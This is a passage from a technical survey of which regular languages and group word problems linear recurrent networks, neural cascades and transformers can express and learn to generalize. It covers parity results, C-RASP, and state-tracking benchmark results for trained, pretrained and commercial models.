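Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues extended the parity result to such matrices in 2025. Their theorem, as reported by Shakerinava and colleagues, is that a linear recurrent network with any number of layers can solve parity at all lengths only if at least one layer has a negative eigenvalue. Grazzi and colleagues then changed Mamba by replacing each multiplier a with 2a − 1, so that the multipliers range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, a model whose matrices are not diagonal. The changes improved results on parity and on some practical tasks.

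DeltaNet treats its state as a memory in which each value belongs to a key, a vector of length 1. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives the update of a later version, Gated DeltaNet. It multiplies the state by

α(I − βkkᵀ)

and adds a new value v under the key k. Here I is the identity matrix, kkᵀ is the matrix that projects onto the direction of k, α is a gate between 0 and 1, and β is the strength of the write. If α is 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − β:

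- β = 0 keeps the whole memory.
- β = 1 erases what the memory holds in the direction of k and replaces it with v.
- β = 2 with v = 0 reverses the direction of k, like a mirror.

The original version limits β to the range from 0 to 1, so no eigenvalue is negative. Extending the range to 2 adds reflections, including swaps. For k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix swaps the two entries of the state. Swaps generate all permutations, so this change lets the model compute more than parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* cites a 2026 proof by Merrill and colleagues that Gated DeltaNet with the extended range can solve the word problem of every finite monoid at fixed precision, if a fixed string of extra symbols precedes the input.

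Grazzi and colleagues showed that tasks such as counting modulo 3 need complex eigenvalues, so negative eigenvalues alone do not let a diagonal model implement every counter. A product of real matrices can have complex eigenvalues even when each matrix has only real ones. For example, two reflections whose keys are 60 degrees apart combine into a rotation by 120 degrees, which returns to its starting point after three steps. DeltaProduct, proposed by Julien Siems and colleagues in 2025, applies several DeltaNet matrices per symbol for this reason. Using more matrices makes the model more expressive but requires more computation.

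### One layer for each commutative factor

Complex diagonal matrices give another way to count modulo k, because a complex multiplier can rotate by any angle. Shakerinava and colleagues determined which groups such models can track at finite precision. A single layer can track a group exactly when the group is commutative. With k layers, a model can track a group G exactly when there is a chain of subgroups

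G = Gₖ ⊵ Gₖ₋₁ ⊵ … ⊵ G₀ = {e},

in which each subgroup is normal in the one before it and each quotient Gᵢ₊₁/Gᵢ is commutative. S3 therefore needs two layers, one for each step of the calculation with rotations and reflections. S4 needs three. No number of layers is enough for A5 or S5. For this architecture the limit does not depend on any conjecture about TC0, whereas the circuit argument does.

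The one-layer result would be easy to prove without the term b, because diagonal matrices commute. With b, the updates need not commute. For example, one input could send h to −h and another could send h to 2 − h, so the result would depend on their order. The proof shows that such a model eventually fails.

Suppose first that some input g shrinks one of the stored numbers towards a fixed value. If g has order m in the group, inserting m copies of g anywhere leaves the product unchanged, but inserting many such blocks erases the information stored in that number. A model that is correct on every sequence therefore does not need the number. For similar reasons, it does not need numbers that grow or drift.

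The remaining possibility is that every input rotates h about some centre. In the example, h → −h is a half turn about 0 and h → 2 − h is a half turn about 1. Applying the first and then the second sends h to h + 2. Repeating the pair makes h grow without bound, even though the group being represented is finite. So for each number, all the inputs must rotate about the same centre, and such rotations commute. In deeper models, the angle and centre of a rotation can depend on the states of earlier layers, as in a cascade.

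Some of these models, such as AUSSM, proposed by Arjun Karuvally and colleagues in 2025, cannot implement flip-flops. AUSSM uses only complex multipliers of absolute value 1, which rotate h but never overwrite it. Mamba can overwrite h but cannot count, so Karuvally and colleagues alternate layers of the two types to supply both kinds of components that a solvable automaton needs.

Shakerinava and colleagues also tested what such models learn. They trained the models on sequences of up to 60 symbols, starting with very short ones, and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The table gives the longest length, from 100 upwards, at which each model was more than 90% accurate. A dash means the model was not that accurate at any of these lengths. "Negative Mamba" is the version with multipliers between −1 and 1, and the last column is a traditional recurrent network.

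| Group | Negative Mamba, 1 layer | Negative Mamba, 2 layers | AUSSM, 1 layer | AUSSM, 2 layers | Traditional, 1 layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| C6 | – | – | 940 | 100 | 1,000 |
| C60 | – | – | 240 | – | – |
| C2 × C4 | – | 360 | 200 | – | 1,000 |
| S3 | – | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| A4 | – | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| A5 | – | – | – | – | – |

Unmodified Mamba failed on every group. Negative Mamba solved C2 × C4 with two layers but not with one. A second layer is also needed in theory, because real multipliers can build C4 only as a cascade of two C2 counters.

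Two-layer AUSSM can in theory represent S3 and A4, but it learned neither, even though each reported result is the best of three random starts after a search over model sizes and training settings. When Shakerinava and colleagues started training close to a known solution for S3, AUSSM learned the task and handled sequences at least four times as long as those in training. Training can therefore stay near a working solution, but it did not find one from a random start. The traditional network also failed on A5, which it can in theory represent, so failing such a test does not by itself show a theoretical limit.

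### Neural cascades

In *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, Knorozova and Ronca (2023) build recurrent networks directly from the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, without requiring linear updates. The neurons form a cascade in which each neuron stores a number x and updates it to tanh(wx + v). The weight w is fixed, and a small feed-forward network computes v from the input and the states of the earlier neurons.

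If w is greater than 1, one neuron can serve as a flip-flop. For w = 2 and v = 0, the update has two stable values, about 0.96 and −0.96, so v = 0 keeps the stored state. An inaccurate state such as 0.5 moves to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95 over the next three steps. With v = 4, even the state −0.96 moves to 0.97, so v = 4 sets the state to high, and v = −4 sets it to low. The neuron corrects small errors while it keeps its state, which a linear recurrence with multiplier 1 cannot do.

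Each flip-flop in a cascade becomes one neuron, so these networks recognize all star-free languages using only positive weights. Knorozova and Ronca also prove that networks with positive weights recognize no other regular languages. When an input repeats, the states of such a network converge, whereas a counter would have to keep switching between outputs that stay clearly distinct.

Either of two changes lifts this limit. The first is to let neurons take input from one another in both directions, which allows networks of flip-flops to recognize every regular language. For example, two flip-flops that hold the same bit can toggle together if each is set to the opposite of the other's state. The second is to use a neuron that multiplies its state by the input instead of adding the two. This neuron can keep or reverse the sign of its state, so it implements C2.

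With negative weights allowed, cascades of sign neurons can recognize (aa)* but still not parity. A sign neuron outputs only the sign of wx + v, so its state x is 1 or −1. If w is negative, a small v toggles the state and a large v sets it, but no input leaves both states unchanged. Relative to a clock that flips at every step, however, toggling at every step keeps the state constant, so the neuron acts as a flip-flop that can read such a clock. Knorozova and Ronca conjecture that a single tanh neuron of the additive kind cannot implement a full group counter either.

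Because the states in this theory are real numbers of unlimited precision, the 2023 result left open whether positive-weight networks could recognize some non-regular languages. Knorozova and Ronca (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity*, ruled this out for languages with a neutral letter. Repeating the neutral letter must not change the answer, yet it drives every neuron towards a value that the update leaves unchanged. For w > 1, at most one such value lies in each of three regions, whose boundaries are ±√(1 − 1/w), or about ±0.71 for w = 2. Only the region matters for the answer, so a three-state automaton can replace each neuron, and a network of n neurons has an equivalent automaton with at most 3ⁿ states. Such a network therefore cannot determine whether a sequence of the numbers −1, 0 and 1 has a positive sum, since this requires an unbounded tally.

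### How arithmetic changes the answer

The results on state-space models also depend on how the computer rounds. In their paper on recurrent networks, Nowak and colleagues analyse real diagonal models with a fixed number format, in which the computer rounds after each multiplication and addition. With floating-point numbers and nonnegative multipliers, every update preserves the order of the possible values. This rules out cycles, as with the rounded sums in attention, so the model recognizes only star-free languages.

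A negative multiplier reverses the order, so the map of a whole word preserves the order if the word contains an even number of negative multipliers and reverses it if the number is odd. Among the permutations of a finite ordered set, only the identity preserves the order and only one reverses it, so a group of such maps has at most two elements. Stacking layers can build larger groups from C2, such as C4, but never C3. Real diagonal models in floating-point arithmetic therefore cannot count modulo 3, or modulo any other number that is not a power of 2. This argument does not apply to complex multipliers, because they act on pairs of real numbers and a rotation does not respect any ordering of the pairs.

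Unsigned integers behave differently because they wrap around. Nowak and colleagues construct a parity recognizer with 4-bit integers, which return to 0 after 15. The state starts at 15, and each 1 in the input adds 8. The first 1 changes the state to 7, since 23 − 16 = 7, and the second returns it to 15. The multiplier is always 1, so the impossibility result of Sarrof and colleagues does not apply to this arithmetic.

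Counting modulo 3 remains impossible. An update z → az + b on 4-bit integers is reversible only if a is odd, which leaves 8 · 16 = 128 reversible updates. These form a group whose order is a power of 2, so none of them has order 3. If any number of layers is allowed, unsigned integers and floating-point numbers with negative multipliers give the same class of languages. However, the floating-point model needs four layers to count modulo 16, while 4-bit integers need only one layer, which adds 1 each time.

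Another common format keeps integers between −c and c by replacing any value outside that range with the nearer limit. With this format, even an update that looks linear can apply a nonlinear function. If c = 7, then subtracting 7, applying the limits and adding 7 leaves 3 unchanged, but turns −2 into −9, then −7, then 0. These three operations compute the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Nowak and colleagues use this to show that such a recurrence can simulate every finite automaton when its matrices are not required to be diagonal.

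This does not contradict the TC0 bound of Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, because their proof regroups the products across the whole input, and regrouping can change the result once the computer applies limits within each step. The usual parallel algorithm for linear recurrences also regroups the products, so it would not reliably reproduce the step-by-step computation that gives the model its extra power.

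Rounding can also let Gated DeltaNet implement a counter in its original form, with β between 0 and 1. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* proves that this model, at fixed precision, solves the word problem of every aperiodic monoid and of some monoids that contain groups. For aperiodic monoids, it needs one layer per flip-flop, with β = 1 to write and β = 0 to keep. For monoids that contain groups, the paper constructs a model for (aa)*, a numerical example that was developed with the AI models Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

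The construction stores every number as a multiple of 1/25 and uses the key k = (−3/5, 4/5). With β = 1, reading the letter a multiplies the state by the matrix with rows (16, 12)/25 and (12, 9)/25. In exact arithmetic this matrix is a projection with eigenvalues 0 and 1, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. But rounding each product to the nearest multiple of 1/25 produces a cycle of length two. Numbers in the table are in units of 1/25.

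| State before a | First entry | Second entry | State after a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 8) | 5.76 + 3.84 → 6 + 4 | 4.32 + 2.88 → 4 + 3 | (10, 7) |
| (10, 7) | 6.40 + 3.36 → 6 + 3 | 4.80 + 2.52 → 5 + 3 | (9, 8) |

The difference between the two entries is 1 after an even number of a's and 3 after an odd number. With an added symbol for which β = 0, which leaves the state unchanged, the construction recognizes parity.

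This is consistent with the theorem of Grazzi and colleagues, which assumes exact arithmetic, and with the result of Nowak and colleagues, which covers only diagonal matrices. All entries of this matrix are positive, so the rounded update preserves the order of two states when each entry of one is at least as large as the corresponding entry of the other. But neither (9, 8) nor (10, 7) is at least as large as the other in both entries, so the update can exchange them. An order-preserving update cannot exchange two different values of a single number, because one is always larger.

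The cycle depends on rounding each product before adding. If the computer adds the exact products and rounds only the sum, (9, 8) still goes to (10, 7), but (10, 7) then stays where it is. The paper's version with two decimal places loses its cycle in the same way. Nowak and colleagues note that standard integer implementations add products in a wider format before rounding, so this counter may not work on real hardware.

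Some counters do not depend on rounding. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* constructs a linear recurrence for (abab)* in exact arithmetic, using the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) for a and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1) for b. Each matrix has 1 as its only eigenvalue, but reading ab applies their product, which has complex eigenvalues and returns every state to its starting point after six repetitions. Neither matrix has the form that DeltaNet requires. A model that can apply both matrices for a single symbol can recognize (aa)* exactly.

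The exact class of languages that the original Gated DeltaNet can recognize at fixed precision is still open. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* proves that the model can solve some problems that are not aperiodic, although one passage in the paper describes it as limited to aperiodic problems. It is unknown whether the model can solve the word problem of every solvable monoid.

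## Which regular languages transformers generalize to longer inputs

A transformer may be able to recognize a language at every input length and still fail to learn it. Many settings of the weights give the right answers on words up to the maximum training length, and the setting that training finds may go wrong on longer words. For this reason, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* that results about what transformers can express do not explain which regular languages they generalize on. For each class of languages those results have produced, trained transformers generalize on some languages inside it and some outside it.

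The Krohn–Rhodes components do not match what transformers learn either. Transformers generalize well on majority, which needs an unbounded count that no finite automaton can keep, but they have trouble with the flip-flop, the simplest component in the decomposition.

### Flip-flops in trained transformers

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols with "write", "read" and "ignore" instructions, where the model has to recall the last bit written. Sarrof and colleagues later built a state-space model for the same task. A two-layer transformer can represent the task, since one attention head can look up the last write.

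In the training strings, 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and the rest were split equally between "read" and "write". The test strings were the same length but had different proportions of these instructions. In the sparse test strings, 98% of instructions were "ignore", so a "write" came about once in 100 instructions instead of once in 10. In the dense ones, only 10% were "ignore". Both kinds of string could occur in training, but very rarely.

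The main model had six layers and 19 million parameters. It seemed to solve the task perfectly on ordinary strings but made scattered errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches, on both sparse and dense ones. The error rate varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed, and even between checkpoints of a single run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data was 100% accurate in all 100 runs.

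They trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes, position encodings and training methods. Some changes cut the error rate by a factor of ten or more, but none removed the errors reliably. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data helped most, and in 6 of 25 such runs they found no errors. Training can therefore produce a working flip-flop when the data contain the difficult cases, but then the model no longer has to generalize to them.

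One cause of the errors is that soft attention spreads over more positions as the input grows. Suppose the last write gets 148 times as much weight as any other position. With 10 other positions it receives 94% of the attention, but with 500 it receives only 23%. This doesn't explain all the errors, because the models also failed on dense strings, where the last write is close. When Liu and colleagues trained the heads to concentrate their attention, errors became rarer, but some heads concentrated on the wrong write.

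These tests varied the gap between a write and a read, but not the length of the string. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied string length in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* and proved that a certain condition guarantees length generalization.

### A guarantee for an idealized learner

For each n, the learner considers transformers for inputs of up to n symbols that give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 symbols. It picks the simplest of these, or very nearly the simplest. The measure of complexity adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision and the size of the weights, among other things.

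Suppose a single algorithm of a suitable kind solves the task at every length. Then, if n is large enough, every transformer the learner picks after training on inputs of up to n/2 symbols is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols. The single algorithm limits the complexity of the learner's choices, and only finitely many underlying algorithms fall within that limit. Each incorrect one makes a mistake at some length, so once the training data include all those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

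Ordinary training does not see every short input and does not minimize this measure, so the theorem is at most a guide to practice. The theorem also gives no bound on how long the training inputs have to be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no computable bound exists for the class of tasks called C-RASP, even for programs with two layers. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP is too broad a target for such bounds. The length needed can be enormous, and transformers fail on some C-RASP tasks, such as parity on words with at most 50 ones.

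### C-RASP

C-RASP is a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. Each line of a program gives every position of the input a truth value or a number. A line can do any of the following:

- test which letter is at the position;
- combine earlier lines with AND, OR and NOT;
- count the positions so far at which an earlier line is true, written #[…];
- add and subtract such counts and compare the result with a constant.

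These operations suit soft attention. A head that attends evenly computes the fraction of positions with some property, and comparing two such fractions at the same position is equivalent to comparing two counts.

The following program recognizes (ab)*:

1. balance = #[a] − #[b]
2. ok = (0 ≤ balance ≤ 1)
3. errors = #[not ok]
4. accept = (errors = 0) and (balance = 0)

On abba, it computes these values:

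| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | b | a |
| balance | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| ok | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The word has as many a's as b's, but the program rejects it because of the error at position 3.

If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, the condition balance ≤ 1 limits nesting to depth 1. Replacing the 1 with k allows nesting up to depth k. Without an upper limit, the program accepts all correctly nested words, which do not form a regular language. Majority needs only the line #[a] > #[b].

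Programs need to subtract counts to express (ab)*. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, study programs that can only add counts. These express the same languages as Li and Cotterell's fixed-precision transformers, and so exactly the languages with R-trivial monoids. For this smaller class, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues could compute a sufficient training length, which grows exponentially with the size of the program. Zetzsche and colleagues showed that an exponential number of training examples is also enough, improving on the earlier doubly exponential bound.

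In the version of C-RASP that Yang, Veseli and colleagues use, the program gives its answer at an end marker after the word, so it cannot test the last letter directly. Without the end marker, C-RASP could recognize the words over {a, b} that end with b, but not the same language with a neutral letter added. The two languages have the same syntactic monoid, so no condition on the syntactic monoid could define the class of languages this version would recognize.

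### Integers in place of finite parts

Yang, Veseli and colleagues describe C-RASP algebraically by replacing the cascade's components with ones that each store an integer. At each letter, a component adds to its integer an amount that may depend on the letter and on the integers in earlier components. In the program for (ab)*, the first component stores the balance and the second stores the number of errors.

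The ordinary wreath product puts no limit on how the amount depends on the earlier integers, so two components are enough to recognize any language, even an undecidable one. For words over {0, 1}, the first component can count the letters read so far, and the second can add 2ⁱ when a 1 arrives and the count is i. After 1011, the first component holds 4 and the second holds 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. Every word produces a different pair, so the cascade can recognize any language with a suitable set of accepting pairs.

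The typed monoids that Andreas Krebs developed in his 2008 thesis prevent this. In the typed wreath product, a component can add only finitely many different amounts, and it can depend on an earlier integer only through comparisons with finitely many fixed thresholds. The final decision uses the same kind of comparison. The component that adds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on violates both restrictions. Under these restrictions, cascades of integers recognize exactly the languages in C-RASP. Each level of nested counting in a C-RASP program requires at most two levels of the cascade.

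We cannot yet tell from this theorem which regular languages belong to C-RASP. A search through all cascades of integers might never end, since there are infinitely many ways to assign amounts to letters and no obvious limit on the number of components.

### A test for regular languages

Yang, Veseli and colleagues solve this problem by removing one integer component at a time and examining what remains of the monoid. They do this using categories, which generalize monoids by not requiring every pair of elements to have a product. They also describe an equivalent but easier-to-follow test on the minimal automaton.

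The test looks at each group of states that can all reach one another, called a strongly connected component. It tries to give every letter σ a weight E(σ) and every state q a total V(q) so that

V(next state) = V(current state) + E(σ)

for every transition inside the component. The weights around every loop then add up to 0, and a count with these weights shows which total the current state has.

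For (ab)*, states 1 and 2 form a component. The letter a leads from 1 to 2 and b leads back, so E(a) + E(b) must be 0. With E(a) = 1 and E(b) = −1, state 1 has total 0 and state 2 has total 1. These weights also distinguish both states from the dead state, as the test requires, because a wrong b in state 1 gives −1 and a wrong a in state 2 gives 2, and neither total occurs inside the component. The weights are therefore sufficient, and the program's second line uses the allowed totals 0 and 1 as its limits.

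The algebraic version needs a little more because it has to separate all six elements of the syntactic monoid. It uses one integer for the balance, one for errors, and a third to distinguish the empty word from ab. These two words differ because inserting the empty word between a and b gives ab, whereas inserting ab gives aabb.

If two states share a total, the test runs another round that treats the same letter read at different totals as different letters, which can be given new weights. The test stops when a round separates no more states. The language is in C-RASP exactly when the test separates all the states in every component from one another and from the states just outside it.

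Counts that do not add up to 0 around every loop do not help the program tell states apart. A word can begin with so many repetitions of a suitable loop that all such counts in a given program are far above or far below every threshold. After that, comparisons that involve them always give the same result. The program can then distinguish states only by the remaining counts, and if these are the same for two states, it gives the same answer from both. But in a minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from only one of the two states, so the program misclassifies some word.

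The flip-flop fails in the first round. "Set to a" leaves state a unchanged, so it forms a loop by itself and must have weight 0. The same is true of "set to b" in state b and of "keep". All weights are therefore 0, so the two states have the same total.

A different input format can avoid this problem. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) record each change of a stored value together with the old value. For a single bit that starts at 0, the current value is then the number of changes from 0 to 1 minus the number from 1 to 0, which C-RASP can compute. They use this format in chains of thought. They also prove that if a chain of thought uses a fixed set of symbols and C-RASP can express it, even with some information about positions, then the language it decides is in TC0. Li and colleagues' result that a chain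 of thought lets transformers recognize every regular language therefore concerns only what the weights can express. If TC0 differs from NC1, Huang and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to the word problem of S5, even with such a chain of thought. Kraus and colleagues recover the guarantee for all computable problems by letting the number of symbols grow with the problem.

### Two similar languages

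Yang, Veseli and colleagues compare two similar languages, (ab + bbaa)* and (ab + aabb)*. Both are star-free and neither has an R-trivial monoid, but transformers trained on words of up to 50 letters and tested on words of up to 150 generalized well on the first and badly on the second.

In both languages, the balance of a's and b's returns to 0 at the end of each block. For (ab + bbaa)*, the balance does not distinguish the state after b from the state after bba:

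| Read so far in the current block | nothing | a | b | bb | bba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Second count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second count separates them. It goes up by 1 when a b takes the balance from 0 to −1, and down by 1 when a b takes it from −1 to −2. The two counts together also detect every wrong letter. For example, an a right after the first b gives a balance of 0 and a second count of 1, a combination that never occurs in a correct block. The language is therefore in C-RASP.

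For (ab + aabb)*, the balance is 1 both after a and after aab. These states differ because another a may follow the first but not the second, but b completes the block from either state. If V₀ is the total at the start of a block, then both states have total V₀ − E(b). Since their totals agree, b counts as the same letter in both states in the next round. Their totals then agree again, and so on in every round, so no program can separate the two states.

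The same problem arises whenever a letter sends two states of a component to the same state within that component, as each of the flip-flop's two "set" inputs does. A language can fail the test even without such merges. In (ab + bba)*, no letter merges two states, but the blocks ab and bba require E(a) + E(b) = 0 and E(a) + 2E(b) = 0, so both weights must be 0 and the language fails.

### The class of regular languages in C-RASP

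Only counts that return to 0 around every loop are useful, and within a component such a count stays within fixed limits. A finite automaton can therefore replace each integer. It moves up and down between the limits and enters a permanent failure state if it crosses one, like an automaton that checks brackets nested to a bounded depth. Define D₁ = (ab)* and Dₖ₊₁ = (aDₖb)*, so that Dₖ contains the correctly nested words of depth at most k. Yang, Veseli and colleagues proved that a regular language is in C-RASP exactly when its syntactic monoid belongs to the class generated by wreath products of the syntactic monoids of D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on.

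Each of these monoids is aperiodic, so by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem a cascade of flip-flops can simulate it. No cascade of bracket checkers can simulate a flip-flop. The regular languages in C-RASP are therefore a strict subset of the star-free languages. They strictly contain the languages with R-trivial monoids, since C-RASP includes (ab)*, whose syntactic monoid is not R-trivial.

An equation gives a quick way to rule languages out. The syntactic monoid of any regular language in C-RASP satisfies

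(xy^ω)^ω x = (xy^ω)^ω

for all x and y, where y^ω is the idempotent power of y. This is the test for R-trivial monoids, applied only when the second factor is idempotent. The flip-flop still fails it, because both of its "set" inputs are idempotent. The monoid of (ab + aabb)* fails it too. But (ab + bba)* satisfies the equation without being in C-RASP, so the equation is necessary but not sufficient.

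The full test runs in time polynomial in the size of the syntactic monoid, and the version for automata in time polynomial in the size of the automaton, but testing whether an automaton's language is star-free is PSPACE-complete. The published code is a simpler version that lists all the loops in a component, so it can take exponential time.

### The experiment on 125 languages

Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested whether membership in C-RASP predicts what transformers learn, using 125 regular languages. They generated 100 from a random grammar, and the other 25 include examples from earlier papers. For each language they trained GPT-2-type transformers on 10,000 words of up to 50 letters, holding back a fifth of them for testing. They also tested the models on 1,000 words from each of nine longer length ranges, from 51–100 letters up to 451–500. The task was to predict the state of the language's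 automaton after every letter.

Two changes to the usual set-up brought the models closer to the theory. The models had no position encodings. They also gave their answers only at separators placed after each letter, so they had to use attention to read the latest letter.

Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but fell quickly on the others, usually soon after 50 letters. Yang, Veseli and colleagues found the same split when they used ten times as much training data for the 100 generated languages, and again on 50 more complicated languages with training words of up to 200 letters.

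The way they selected models affects what the positive results mean. For each language, they tried 54 combinations of model size and learning rate. If none reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths, they tried another 24 with larger models. Among the settings that reached 100%, they kept the one with the highest accuracy on the longest test words. They then retrained with new random seeds, up to 1,000 times, until five runs were perfect at the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five.

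For languages in C-RASP, the plots therefore show that models trained with some setting and seed generalize, but not how often ordinary training would succeed. Averages over the five runs show the same division between languages inside and outside C-RASP, but they leave out runs that failed at the training lengths, and the settings were still chosen using the test results. For languages outside C-RASP, this selection strengthens the evidence, because even the models chosen for their performance on long words failed to generalize.

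The experiment provides little evidence about the exact boundary of C-RASP, because few of the languages satisfy the equation without being in C-RASP. The equation alone would have predicted almost all of the results. Yang, Veseli and colleagues added languages with counters, such as (aa)*, which are not even star-free, to get a larger comparison group.

The results also differ from those of Li and Cotterell, whose transformers failed on every language without an R-trivial monoid, including (ab)*. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that only three of the languages in that study were in C-RASP but not R-trivial. The tasks differed too, since Li and Cotterell's models had to decide whether a whole word was in the language. Naming the state after every letter gives a model far more information about the automaton during training.

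Ordinary language models have position encodings and direct access to the latest token, and both can make a task easier. For example, a model that can see the last letter easily recognizes words that end with b, although this language is outside C-RASP. Yang, Veseli and colleagues reply that a model that tracks a state should still work when the input contains extra symbols that don't change the state, and adding such symbols makes this language hard for transformers. Huang and colleagues define a larger version of C-RASP that can also use some information about positions, but no known algorithm decides which regular languages belong to it.

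## How well the classes predict trained models

The experiment on 125 languages tested one class, C-RASP, on small transformers. Two studies from late 2026 compare several classes. One groups state-tracking tasks by their Krohn–Rhodes parts and tests several architectures on them, including commercial language models. The other tests seven theories of transformers on the same 19 tasks.

### Four levels of state tracking

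In November 2026 Jackson Petty, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published the StateBench benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Each item is a list of assignments to variables, and the model has to work out the final value of every variable. The table shows how a swap of x and y is written at each of the benchmark's four levels when x = 4 and y = 9.

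| Level | Krohn–Rhodes parts | The swap becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | flip-flops that can be turned on but not off | x ← 4, y ← 9 | 4, 9 |
| Aperiodic | flip-flops | x ← 9, y ← 4 | 9, 4 |
| Solvable | flip-flops and cyclic counters | x ← x + 5, y ← y + 95 (modulo 100) | 9, 4 |
| General | flip-flops and any simple groups | t ← x, x ← y, y ← t | 9, 4 |

Petty and colleagues generate the general item first and derive the others from it, so at the top three levels the variables hold the same values at every step and only the instructions differ. The R-trivial version repeats each variable's initial value. Every general item contains 1 to 64 assignments of a new constant, which act as resets.

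The two hardest levels are narrower than their names suggest. The solvable items need only counters modulo 100 with resets, so noncommutative groups such as S3 never occur. The general items have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, not counting the scratch variable t. Swaps of four variables generate S4, which is solvable, so only the items with 8 or 16 variables involve a non-solvable group.

### Models trained on StateBench

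Petty and colleagues trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on items with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on items with up to 64,000. The models had to choose the correct final state from five candidates. The six architectures were transformers with and without position encodings, Gated DeltaNets with and without negative eigenvalues, and hybrids that combine attention layers with either kind of Gated DeltaNet.

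| Architecture | R-trivial and aperiodic | Solvable | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position encodings | fails just beyond 256 assignments | fails beyond the training lengths | not fully learned even at the training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary position encodings | works up to about 10 times the training length | fails beyond the training lengths | not fully learned even at the training lengths |
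| Gated DeltaNet, nonnegative eigenvalues | perfect | perfect | perfect up to 256, then fails |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues of both signs | perfect | perfect | works up to about 10 times the training length |
| Hybrids | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | works further with eigenvalues of both signs |

The ranking on the general level fits the theory. Transformers did worst, and negative eigenvalues helped the recurrent models on longer inputs. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* reports a similar split between transformers and suitable linear recurrent networks on permutations written as program code, with print statements that reveal parts of the state.

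Other results do not match the classes' predictions. Fixed-precision transformers can represent every R-trivial task at all lengths, yet the transformers without position encodings failed on these tasks as soon as the inputs were longer than those in training. The models that Yang, Veseli and colleagues selected did generalize on such languages. Gated DeltaNets with eigenvalues of both signs can represent the whole general level, but the trained ones failed at about ten times the training length.

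It was also surprising that Gated DeltaNets with nonnegative eigenvalues succeeded on the solvable level. In exact arithmetic, these models cannot recognize parity at all lengths, so they cannot count modulo 100 at all lengths either, since that includes counting modulo 2. Resets do not explain the result, because the longest chains of dependent assignments in the solvable items have more than 21,000 steps. Rounding can create counters, as in the construction for (aa)*, but Petty and colleagues did not examine whether the trained models use one. The five-way choice may also have helped, since a model that tracks only some of the variables can often rule out wrong candidates.

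### Pretrained models

The next experiment used models pretrained on ordinary text but not trained on StateBench. The largest were two open models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo-3 and its hybrid version Olmo-3-Hybrid. Petty and colleagues also pretrained several smaller models on the same data. They wrote each item in six formats, including program code, instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, and descriptions of people moving between rooms, and reported each model's best format.

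Nearly all the models did well on R-trivial items. The 7B models reached only about 90% on aperiodic items, and accuracy fell as the items got longer. Every model scored at chance on general items of every length.

The circuit classes cannot explain failures on the shortest items, which have about ten assignments. Any small network could store the answers to a task of that size, and Olmo-3-Hybrid belongs to a family that can represent the task at every length. Models also did much better when the same sequence was worded as "magic numbers" hidden in a text than as spreadsheet instructions, although the monoid is identical.

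### Frontier models and written reasoning

Petty and colleagues also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models had to write out the final state, and all four did well on the R-trivial and aperiodic levels. On the solvable and general levels, their accuracy fell to chance (close to zero here) as the inputs grew from 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

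This looks like the line between automata with and without counters, but the star-free, AC0 and TC0 upper bounds apply only to models that answer without a chain of thought. Petty and colleagues call the four systems "reasoning LLMs" but do not report their reasoning settings or output limits. At least Claude Opus 5.5 must have reasoned before answering, because its reasoning cannot be turned off, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

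Output limits can greatly affect results. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, retested three of the models on StateBench items of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, limiting their output to 16,384 tokens, including reasoning. Lee then gave the two GPT-6 models four times that limit and a high reasoning setting. In a separate condition, the models only had to list each change, and an ordinary program combined the changes. Each row of the table covers 30 items.

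| Model and level | Correct | Reached the limit | Correct with the higher limit | Correct when a program combined the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, solvable | 17 | 13 | – | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, general | 4 | 24 | – | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, solvable | 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
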